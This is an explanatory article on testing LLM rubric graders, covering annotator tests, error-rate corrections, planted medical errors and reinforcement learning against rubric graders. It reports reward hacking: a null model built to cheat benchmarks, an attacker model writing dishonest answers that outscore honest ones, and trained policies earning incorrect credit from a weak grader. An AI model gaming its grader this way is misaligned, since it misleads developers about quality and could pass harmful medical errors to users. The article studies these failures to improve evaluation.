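Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid choosing a correct label. They compare the grader with one annotator at a time and use the other annotators as the standard. With three physicians, A, B and C, the test works as follows:

1. Set A aside. For each item, find the share of B and C who agree with A, and the share who agree with the grader.
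2. Give the grader a win if its share is at least as high as A's, and give A a win if A's share is at least as high as the grader's. In a tie, both win.
3. Use a t-test to check whether A's win rate exceeds the grader's by less than a chosen margin.
4. Repeat this for B and C, and correct for running several tests. The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of the physicians.

Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.10 for crowd workers, because human labels cost more than a grader's. A grader can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. If each physician wins on 90% of items and the grader on 80%, the 10-point gap is within the margin for experts, so the grader will pass given enough items.

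On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompt. On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, no model passed until the prompt included four worked examples. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for features of colour but struggled with features of shape, such as asymmetry. Passing on one feature is therefore poor evidence that a model will pass on another, even within the same task.

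The test assumes that the remaining annotators together approximate the truth, and that the sampled items resemble those the grader will mark later. It is also easier to pass when the annotators are weak, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree and to use a margin below 0.10 if they agree poorly. When three physicians give yes-or-no verdicts, contested items have little influence, because whenever B and C split, A and the grader each agree with exactly one of them and therefore tie.

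Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which adapts their method to other data, describes the original requirement as three annotators per item. Most HealthBench items have two. Each annotator also has to mark enough items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, so the individual tests were too weak for the pass rate to be informative.

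For training, the larger limitation is that the test, like macro F1, treats false positives and false negatives alike. A grader could pass even if all its errors were false positives.

### Making graders agree with one another

Using graders alone to find unclear criteria would avoid the expense of collecting three expert labels per item. Han and Kim (2026) tested this approach in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split rubrics into small clauses, and the researchers ranked the clauses by how often pairs of graders disagreed about them on a development set. The editor then rewrote the most contested clauses, using the graders' conflicting explanations but no human labels. As a control, it rewrote the same number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

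Han and Kim then ran the graders on new items. They measured agreement among the graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They used Kendall's tau to measure the graders' agreement with experts on the summaries. Tau is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Rubric for the news summaries | Among graders (alpha) | With experts (tau) |
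|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement among the graders by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small effect in either direction is possible. As a control, rewriting other clauses barely changed agreement among the graders, which shows that the choice of clauses mattered.

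The method had no clear effect on two other datasets, HealthBench and a set of chat replies. HealthBench was a weak test because the editor changed only five of its 34 criteria, and those five covered 15% of the items. Three of the five graders were Claude models, like the editor, so they may have interpreted its edits more similarly than unrelated graders would.

Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor cannot know which reading of an ambiguous clause the human annotators had in mind, so it can choose one that every grader follows but the annotators never intended. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among graders to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

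Graders can also agree on a clear mistake. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim gave the graders an invented answer containing only questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed, but then returned "met". GPT-6 Luna also returned a passing score, without an explanation. A developer who saw only the scores would have counted this as agreement.

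### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

With settled labels, a developer can estimate how often the grader makes each kind of error and adjust its average score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. It uses two rates:

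- Sensitivity is the share of truly met criteria that the grader marks as met.
- Specificity is the share of truly unmet criteria that the grader marks as not met.

In the invented example of 1,000 decisions, sensitivity is 700/770, or 0.909, and specificity is 150/230, or 0.652.

Let $\theta$ be the true share of criteria that are met and $p$ the share that the grader marks as met. The grader's "met" verdicts come from met criteria that it credits correctly and unmet criteria that it credits by mistake:

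$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives

$$p = \theta(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1) + 1-\text{specificity},$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

The grader marked 78% of the criteria as met. The formula corrects this to (0.780 + 0.652 − 1) / (0.909 + 0.652 − 1) = 0.77, the same share that the experts marked as met.

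The raw score was only one point off because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled, which won't happen for every model. If a weaker model truly met 40% of criteria and the error rates stayed the same, the grader would report 57.2%, but the correction would still recover 40%. The correction is useful mainly because a developer can label one set of outputs and then correct the scores of better and worse models without new labels.

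The corrected score needs a wider confidence interval than the raw one, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues approximate its variance as

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}\,(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}\,(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of newly graded decisions, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of unmet and met criteria in the labelled set. For 1,000 new decisions scored by the example grader, the 95% interval is about ±5.9 points around 77%. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would be ±2.6 points around 78%. Grading more outputs helps only so much. Even with unlimited new decisions, the interval can't shrink below about ±3.8 points, because the labelled set is still the same size. These figures also treat every decision as independent.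 Criteria applied to the same answer usually aren't, so the real intervals would be wider.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Using the experts' labels directly is sometimes better. If experts marked 1,000 of the new model's decisions, their average would have an interval of about ±2.6 points, narrower than the corrected grader could achieve with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues also found that direct human evaluation was more precise than the corrected score on Chatbot Arena for all seven graders they examined. By their formula, if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for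 the corrected score to be more precise.

The method also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the experts either agreed or have already settled their disagreements. Suppose a perfect grader is tested against labels from single physicians, who err on 14% of items, in a set where half the criteria are truly met. Its sensitivity and specificity will both appear to be 0.86. If a new model truly meets 70% of criteria, the grader will correctly report 70%, but the formula will wrongly raise this to 77.8%. The corrected score wouldn't match the physicians' own average either, which would be about 64%.

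### When the error rates change

The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same for the new outputs as for the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues note that this assumption can fail if length, style or type of prompt affects the grader. They suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. This works only for features that the developer has thought to measure and that appear in the labelled set.

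Optimisation against the grader can break the assumption by changing the grader's error rates, even when true quality doesn't improve. Experiments that train models against rubric graders have measured an increase in false positives. Suppose a policy in the 1,000-decision example learns to write responses that get credit for criteria they don't meet. Specificity falls from 0.65 to 0.40, while true quality stays at 77% and sensitivity at 0.909. The grader's reported score is now 0.77 × 0.909 + 0.23 × 0.60, or 83.8%. With the old error rates, the formula corrects this to 87.3%, which is further from the true 77%.

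| Outputs | True share met | Specificity | Grader's figure | Corrected with the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labelled set | 77.0% | 0.65 | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| Weaker model | 40.0% | 0.65 | 57.2% | 40.0% |
| Policy that exploits the grader | 77.0% | 0.40 | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| Policy that really improved | 87.3% | 0.65 | 83.8% | 87.3% |

The last two rows have the same raw scores and the same corrected scores, so no calculation on the scores alone can tell them apart. The correction also enlarges the false gain, from 5.8 points in the raw score to 10.3 in the corrected score, because the formula divides every change by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.56 here. This number is smaller for a worse grader, so the correction magnifies changes more.

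A grader's error rates can differ this much between ordinary models too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the grader, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (where 0 is no better than guessing) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

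| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong estimate worse, and its interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. Estimating the rates separately removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, another correction method, starts from the experts' average on a labelled sample of the model's own outputs and refines it using the grader's scores on the remaining outputs. When the grader is poor, PPI++ relies mainly on the experts' labels. Here it got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

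Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates for each model and checking whether they differ. A shared correction can mislead even when this check finds no clear difference. In mathematics, the grader's quality did not differ clearly between the two models, and their true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

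A policy late in training may differ from its starting point as much as two separate models do, so its outputs need their own expert labels. If experts mark 1,000 decisions on the exploiting policy's outputs, they will find that the grader's specificity has fallen to 0.40, and the formula will again give 77%. But the interval will be at least ±6.9 points, however many more outputs the grader scores. Averaging the experts' 1,000 labels directly would give an interval of about ±2.6 points, so the correction adds little once those labels exist.

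## Tests with planted errors and empty answers

Agreement studies need experts to label every item, and experts often disagree. Tests with planted errors take much less expert time. A developer changes one thing in an answer that clearly makes it worse, then has the grader score both versions with the same rubric. The altered version should score lower. The developer can also make a change that shouldn't affect the score, such as new formatting, and then any difference between the two scores is a grading mistake.

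This design tests the rubric along with the grader. The chest-pain rubric has no criterion for aspirin dose, and an agreement study can't detect that gap. A tester who changes "one tablet" to "thirty tablets" in a safe reply will find the gap, because both versions get the same score.

### Paired AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. The paired version compares each answer only with its own altered copy. For $N$ pairs, let $S(a_i^+)$ be the score of the better answer in pair $i$ and $S(a_i^-)$ the score of the worse one. Then

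$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}\left[S(a_i^+) > S(a_i^-)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\left[S(a_i^+) = S(a_i^-)\right]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. A pair therefore counts 1 if the better answer scores higher, one half for a tie, and 0 if the worse answer scores higher. Here are five invented pairs.

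| Pair | Original | With the error | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

The total is 3 out of 5, so the paired AUROC is 0.6. A perfect grader would get 1. A grader that tied every pair or picked at random would get 0.5, so it helps to see the share of ties as well. The measure also ignores the size of the difference, so an error that lowers the score by 0.01 counts as much as one that lowers it by 0.5.

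### False answers that the rubric could anticipate

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) used paired tests to study rubric grading in medicine. The pairs came from MedHallu, a dataset that gives each medical research question a correct answer and a plausible false one written by a language model. Many of the correct answers quoted results from the study behind the question, which gave them an unfair advantage, so the team kept only the 490 pairs in which the correct answer made sense on its own. Of these, 195 are "hard", meaning MedHallu's panel of three models had the most trouble spotting the false answer.

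Three graders scored every pair with three kinds of rubric. The team wrote a generic rubric of 12 criteria, such as accuracy, that could apply to any medical answer. OpenRubrics, a model that writes rubrics, produced general principles for each question. RubricHub, a more elaborate procedure, produced long lists of specific facts.

| Rubric | Criteria per question | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
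|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12 | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics | 8.4 on average | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub | 28.8 on average | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

With the generic rubric, the paired AUROC depended heavily on the grader. On the hard pairs, Qwen3-14B scored the false answer higher 46.7% of the time and the correct one higher only 26.2%. The RubricHub lists narrowed the gap between graders because they supplied facts that the weaker graders may have lacked. But GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics, which is only partly specific, than with the generic rubric, perhaps because the generic rubric directly covers medical accuracy and GPT-4.1 has enough medical knowledge to judge it.

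To find out which criteria helped the grader detect the false answer, Farrow and colleagues sorted the RubricHub criteria for the hard pairs into those that someone could check in a reference book and those that require judgment, for example about tone or completeness. About 79% were checkable. When the team removed these, GPT-4.1's paired AUROC on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The share of pairs in which the false answer scored higher did not change significantly, so the drop in AUROC came mainly from ties.

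Even 0.792 overstates how well the rubric would work on ordinary benchmarks. RubricHub wrote its criteria from the research abstract that the correct answer came from, so the rubric contained much of the solution. A small language model that only checked whether the abstract supported each answer, without a rubric, did about as well. Ordinary benchmarks rarely have a source that matches the answer so closely.

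### Errors planted in good answers

The main experiment used benchmarks with their own rubrics. OpenAI's o3 answered 500 of HealthBench's 5,000 questions. Two other models decided which of 13 types of error could apply to each answer, and only the types they agreed on were used. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then inserted one error without reference to the rubric, changing as little else as possible. A program checked the size of the edit, and another model checked that the error was present, could plausibly affect the patient's care and read naturally. The team dropped any edit that failed twice. They did the same with LiveMedBench and HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's set of tasks from clinicians' work.

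| Benchmark | Pairs | Original higher | Tie | Altered higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

On all three benchmarks, most of the planted errors did not change the score. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with about 11 in HealthBench, so an error there has fewer chances to affect a criterion.

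To check whether the errors were trivial, the team asked 12 reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two senior physiotherapists and a clinical pharmacist) to look at 117 of the HealthBench pairs. Two reviewers saw each pair, with the edit highlighted, and said whether the edit could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. The two reviewers gave the same answer on 69.2% of pairs.

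The next table gives the HealthBench results for each type of error. The last column is the share of the 18 reviews per type in which the clinician said the error could change care.

| Error | What the edit does | Pairs | Tie | Paired AUROC | Could change care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 55 | 24% | 0.846 | 100% |
| Treatment error | Recommends treatment that contradicts the evidence | 233 | 34% | 0.774 | 94% |
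| Missed contraindication | Recommends a treatment unsafe for this patient | 44 | 39% | 0.761 | 94% |
| Over-triage | Urges emergency care without need | 103 | 42% | 0.675 | 72% |
| Omission | Removes a critical step or warning | 226 | 56% | 0.615 | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Names the wrong condition | 118 | 56% | 0.593 | 78% |
| Overgeneralisation | Extends a finding to too many people | 211 | 70% | 0.552 | 67% |
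| Dosage error | Changes the amount, frequency or timing | 146 | 69% | 0.541 | 100% |
| Overconfidence | States an uncertain conclusion as certain | 73 | 73% | 0.541 | 67% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds a condition without support | 42 | 67% | 0.524 | 72% |
| Threshold error | Changes a cut-off or target number | 228 | 72% | 0.518 | 100% |
| Evidence fabrication | Cites a study or guideline that doesn't exist | 436 | 66% | 0.516 | 50% |
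| Failure to seek information | Removes a needed question or test | 6 | 67% | 0.335 | 56% |

The last row has only six pairs, so its result is unreliable. Among the other rows, dosage and threshold errors stand out because the grades for them were close to chance, even though every reviewer who saw one said it could change care.

Reviewers agreed much less about fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage. One reviewed answer about hair transplants cited an invented registry study for a survival figure that was already correct. A physiotherapist said this wouldn't change the patient's care, while a doctor said the patient might be more likely to consent. These four types make up about a third of the HealthBench pairs, but they don't explain the many ties. Among the other nine types, about 57% of pairs still tie, compared with 59% of all pairs.

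Farrow and colleagues conclude that the main problem is coverage, meaning whether any criterion mentions the fact that the error changes. A rubric's author can anticipate an error such as telling a patient with warning signs to wait, but can't list every number an answer might get wrong. HealthBench's question-specific criteria separated the pairs better than the criteria it shares across questions (paired AUROC 0.61 versus 0.54).

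The grader also matters. The team regraded 2,039 pairs, in which a different model had injected the errors, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 in place of GPT-4.1. Overall paired AUROC rose only from 0.608 with GPT-4.1 to 0.656 with Gemini and 0.619 with GLM. But with Gemini, it rose from 0.51 to 0.78 for additional diagnoses and from 0.59 to 0.72 for wrong diagnoses. The rubrics were the same, so GPT-4.1 must have failed to apply criteria that Gemini could. For threshold errors, all three graders stayed at about 0.54, as would be expected if the rubrics lacked a relevant criterion.

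Some of the wins and losses are also noise. When GPT-4.1 regraded the original 1,921 pairs on another day, the outcome changed for 13.1% of them, but the paired AUROC barely changed, from 0.594 to 0.598. A changed verdict on one criterion can turn a tie into a win or a loss, but over many pairs these changes largely cancel out.

Errors were also harder to detect in longer answers. The team planted errors in answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker model than o3 whose typical answer is less than half as long. The paired AUROC was 0.664 for OpenBioLLM-70B and 0.608 for o3. Length explained only part of the gap. A grader tested on a weak model's short answers may therefore look more sensitive than it will be on a strong model's long ones.

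Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. They used a tenth of HealthBench because of cost, their list of errors is incomplete, and they planted the errors instead of collecting mistakes that models make on their own. No one checked that o3's original answers were free of errors, so an edit could occasionally have replaced one mistake with another.

### Adding criteria and checking claims

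To catch the errors that the rubric missed, Farrow and colleagues turned their list of error types into criteria and tested them on part of HealthBench. With the new criteria, the grader detected 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of over-triage and 61.8% of treatment errors. These rates are close to a best case, because the criteria described exactly the kinds of error that the team had planted. The grader also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

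The team then tried a method that doesn't depend on the rubric. A model splits the answer into claims, searches the web for each one and decides whether the results support it. They applied it to 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, excluding error types that only remove text. The model selected the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it found about 78% of the planted errors. It did especially well on fabricated evidence, dosage errors and additional diagnoses, where the rubrics had done badly.

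It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, so a developer who rejected every answer with a flagged claim would reject more than half of them. Some of the flagged claims may be genuine mistakes by o3, and others may be true claims that the search failed to confirm, but nobody checked them independently. Ordinary grading, unlike a paired test, has no known false claim and no clean copy to compare with, so someone would have to review all the flags.

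### Answers with no merit

A tester can also submit an answer that deserves no credit, so no expert is needed to label it. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) tested three popular benchmarks with a "null model", which returns the same text for every question. The researchers designed the text to get high scores from the grader.

The null model reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for answer length, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues assumed that they could not see the benchmarks' questions, so the null model's text had to work on questions it was not written for. The result shows that a high score could come from something other than a good answer, which a comparison on ordinary answers would not have revealed. It doesn't show that these graders ranked ordinary models badly.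 Zheng and colleagues called for benchmarks to add defences against cheating.

In the earlier version of Arena-Hard-Auto, described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a fixed older model. LMArena, the organisation behind the benchmark, has since released version 2.0 with new judgments, as the file history of its *arena-hard-viewer* shows. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a third-party summary, version 2.0 has 500 new difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as graders. It can also adjust for style, including the length of answers.

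The 2025 score therefore applies to a grader and a set of prompts that the benchmark has replaced. The new version may still be vulnerable to null answers, because the style adjustment is meant to account for how real answers are presented, and the new grader may have weaknesses of its own. Only a new test with null answers could show whether the problem remains.

Developers can run simpler tests on any grader by giving it an empty reply, a fixed paragraph or a good answer to a different question. They should work out beforehand what each one scores under the rubric. An empty reply scores 0.2 under the chest-pain rubric, so a grader that returns 0.2 has applied the rubric correctly, and the flaw is in the scoring formula.

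### Tasks that cannot be done

An answer can also be worthless because it claims to have done something impossible. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 169 tasks, each of which calls for a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support, for example because the evidence is too thin or the sources contradict each other. An honest answer has to say so. Each task has a certificate listing what an honest answer must say and must not claim.

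Qin and colleagues were testing models that write rubrics. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model under test reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric. It doesn't see the certificate, and the prompt doesn't mention that the task is impossible.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
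3. A grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score the attacker's answer and a prepared honest answer.
4. A verifier, also Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

A rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. One task is to give a single definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence on hospital patients. A rubric from a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance of benefit. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents don't support any probability, scored 36.

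Qin and colleagues gave 150 tasks to all 11 rubric-writing models, and the share of rubrics the attacker exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. The range was 36% to 98% on 45 difficult tasks, but they chose these because at least two of three reference models failed on them, so the higher rates are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The failures were concentrated in a few kinds of task. For the three Claude models with a full breakdown, the rate was 52% to 60% on tasks with insufficient evidence and zero on tasks with a false premise.

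A crude rubric that rewarded decisive answers and penalised hedging failed on 64% of the difficult tasks, and seven of the 11 models produced rubrics that did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that a detailed rubric can guide the attacker, since a criterion such as "state the threshold" rewards exactly the claim that the evidence doesn't support. Specific criteria helped on MedHallu, and they do help when the specific fact is right, but here the rubric's author asked for facts that didn't exist.

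Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate on the difficult tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, without correcting for testing three models. Rubrics built directly from the certificates had no failures in 45 tasks. This shows that a better rubric is possible, but the verifier used the same certificates, so any mistake in them would affect both the rubrics and the verifier.

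The exploitation rate depends heavily on the verifier, the model that decides whether each attack violated the certificate. Qin and colleagues took 45 attacks, kept the rubrics and scores fixed, and changed only the verifier. The rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three flagged the 15 attacks that Opus had flagged, so those cases are the most certain. No independent expert settled the rest. In an earlier check on different texts, one of the benchmark's authors had agreed with the Opus verifier on 38 of 40 answers. A tester who plants a dosage error knows what changed, but these attacks need another model to decide whether the answer is bad, so the labels are again open to dispute.

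### How planted errors differ from errors that training finds

Paired tests can reveal a missing criterion that an agreement study would not, and they can show which kinds of error a grader is least likely to penalise. They don't show how often a model makes those errors, because the tester chooses how many to plant. A paired AUROC of 0.54 for dosage errors, for example, doesn't measure what share of a model's real answers contain one. Experts still have to read ordinary outputs to find that out.

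The ties in Farrow and colleagues' tests show that the reward wouldn't discourage those errors, but not that a policy would learn to make them, because an error that leaves the score unchanged gains the policy nothing directly. Training could still increase such errors if they accompany something the grader rewards. For instance, a policy that earns points for more specific advice may also include more wrong numbers, and the grader won't deduct points for them. A rubric that rewards inclusion over correctness creates this situation.

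Training could directly reinforce only the errors that raise the score. On HealthBench, the altered answer scored higher in 11.2% of pairs. Some of these cases are noise, and a single regrading isn't enough to determine how many. To find weaknesses that a policy could learn to exploit, a tester should look for edits that raise the score repeatedly across many questions, because a policy learns from its average reward across prompts.

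An injection model that makes one small edit without reference to the rubric is unlikely to find such a strategy. The attacker in *ImpossibleRubrics* comes closer because it writes for a high score, but unlike most policies, it reads each rubric before answering. A policy usually sees only the question and must learn from its rewards what tends to score well. It also starts from ordinary answers, so it can't learn a trick it never tries. The null model's text worked across many questions, but an ordinary policy might never produce anything like it.

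Qin and colleagues tested weaker pressure on 18 of the difficult tasks. A Claude Sonnet model wrote five answers to each task without seeing the rubric or being told to cheat, and the grader picked the one that scored highest on a rubric written by an Opus model. It picked an honest answer in all 13 tasks that had one. The other five tasks had no honest answers, so 27.8% of the chosen answers violated the certificate, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. A deliberate attacker could exploit many such rubrics on these tasks, but mild selection with them still yielded honest answers more often than random choice did.

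Drawing five samples from an unchanged model puts far less pressure on the grader than a training run does, because each training update makes the highest-scoring kinds of answer more common in the next round. The result still shows that an attacker's success rate can't be taken as the rate that optimisation would produce. A planted error can prove that a weakness exists, but whether a policy will find that weakness, or one that no tester thought to plant, depends on what the policy tries during training and how the grader scores it.

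## Experiments that train a model against a rubric grader

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained one model with a weak grader and again with a strong one, in both medicine and science, to see which weaknesses it would exploit. Three more capable models re-scored its answers throughout training. The trained model exploited both grader errors and gaps in the rubric.

Commercial developers appear to train on rubrics too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as models whose technical reports suggest that their developers used rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation.

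### How rubric scores change a model

Mahmoud and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, 16 in their runs, without seeing the rubric. The grader scores each answer against the rubric, and the algorithm turns each score $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

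It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Because it compares answers only within the group, wrongly crediting one answer changes every answer's advantage. In this invented group of four, the grader wrongly gives answer D an extra 0.30.

| Answer | Correct score | Distance from mean (0.600) | Score with the false credit | Distance from mean (0.675) |
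|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.200 | 0.80 | +0.125 |
| B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.075 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.100 | 0.50 | −0.175 |
| D | 0.50 | −0.100 | 0.80 | +0.125 |

Training should have discouraged D, but it now reinforces D as strongly as A, the best answer. It also discourages B, whose score was correct. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) identifies this change of sign as the way a grader's mistakes corrupt training.

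### The graders and the panel

The main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. Within each field, the two runs differed only in the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 was not used in training.

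Mahmoud and colleagues compared each training grader with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's answers. They also compared all the models with about 3,200 expert labels per field, which covered answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to 100 prompts in each field.

| Grader | Agreement with panel, medicine | Agreement with panel, science | Macro F1 with experts, medicine | Macro F1 with experts, science |
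|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 0.763 | 0.745 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| Panel members | | | 0.797 to 0.809 | 0.794 to 0.813 |

The weak grader's macro F1 with the experts is only about 4 to 6 points below the strong grader's. A developer who saw only those two columns might reasonably choose the cheaper model. The panel members match the experts no better than the strong grader does, so the expert scores give little reason to side with the panel when it disagrees with the strong grader.

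### The exploitation rate

A rising training score can reflect real improvement, false credit or both. To separate them, the team looked at the criteria that the policy had just started to earn. Every 25 training steps, they saved a checkpoint and had it answer the same 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The new credit is incorrect if all three panel members mark the criterion as not met. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited weight that is incorrect:

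$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N},$$

where $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Here is an invented example with one answer and five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Training grader before | Training grader now | Panel members crediting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call emergency services | 5 | met | met | 3 |
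| Chew an aspirin, unless allergic | 3 | not met | met | 0 |
| Sit down and rest | 2 | not met | met | 3 |
| List the signs of a heart attack | 4 | not met | met | 1 |
| Ask when the pain began | 1 | not met | not met | 0 |

The three newly credited criteria have a total weight of 9. Only the aspirin criterion counts as incorrect, so the rate is 3/9, or 33%. If two rejections were enough, the heart-attack criterion would count too, and the rate would be 7/9, or 78%.

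Mahmoud and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because of this strict rule. The figures are lower bounds only if the panel is right whenever all three members reject a criterion. The panel's unanimous verdicts had a macro F1 of about 0.80 against the experts' labels, so some of those rejections are probably wrong.

| Field | Weak grader, first measurement | Weak grader, end of training | Strong grader, throughout |
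|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end of the weak-grader runs, most of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the whole panel rejected. The strong grader's rate showed no upward trend. Its remaining errors are harder to interpret because some may be the panel's mistakes instead. The team repeated the weak medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The panel judged the larger policies' answers to be better, but these policies were no less prone to exploiting the grader.

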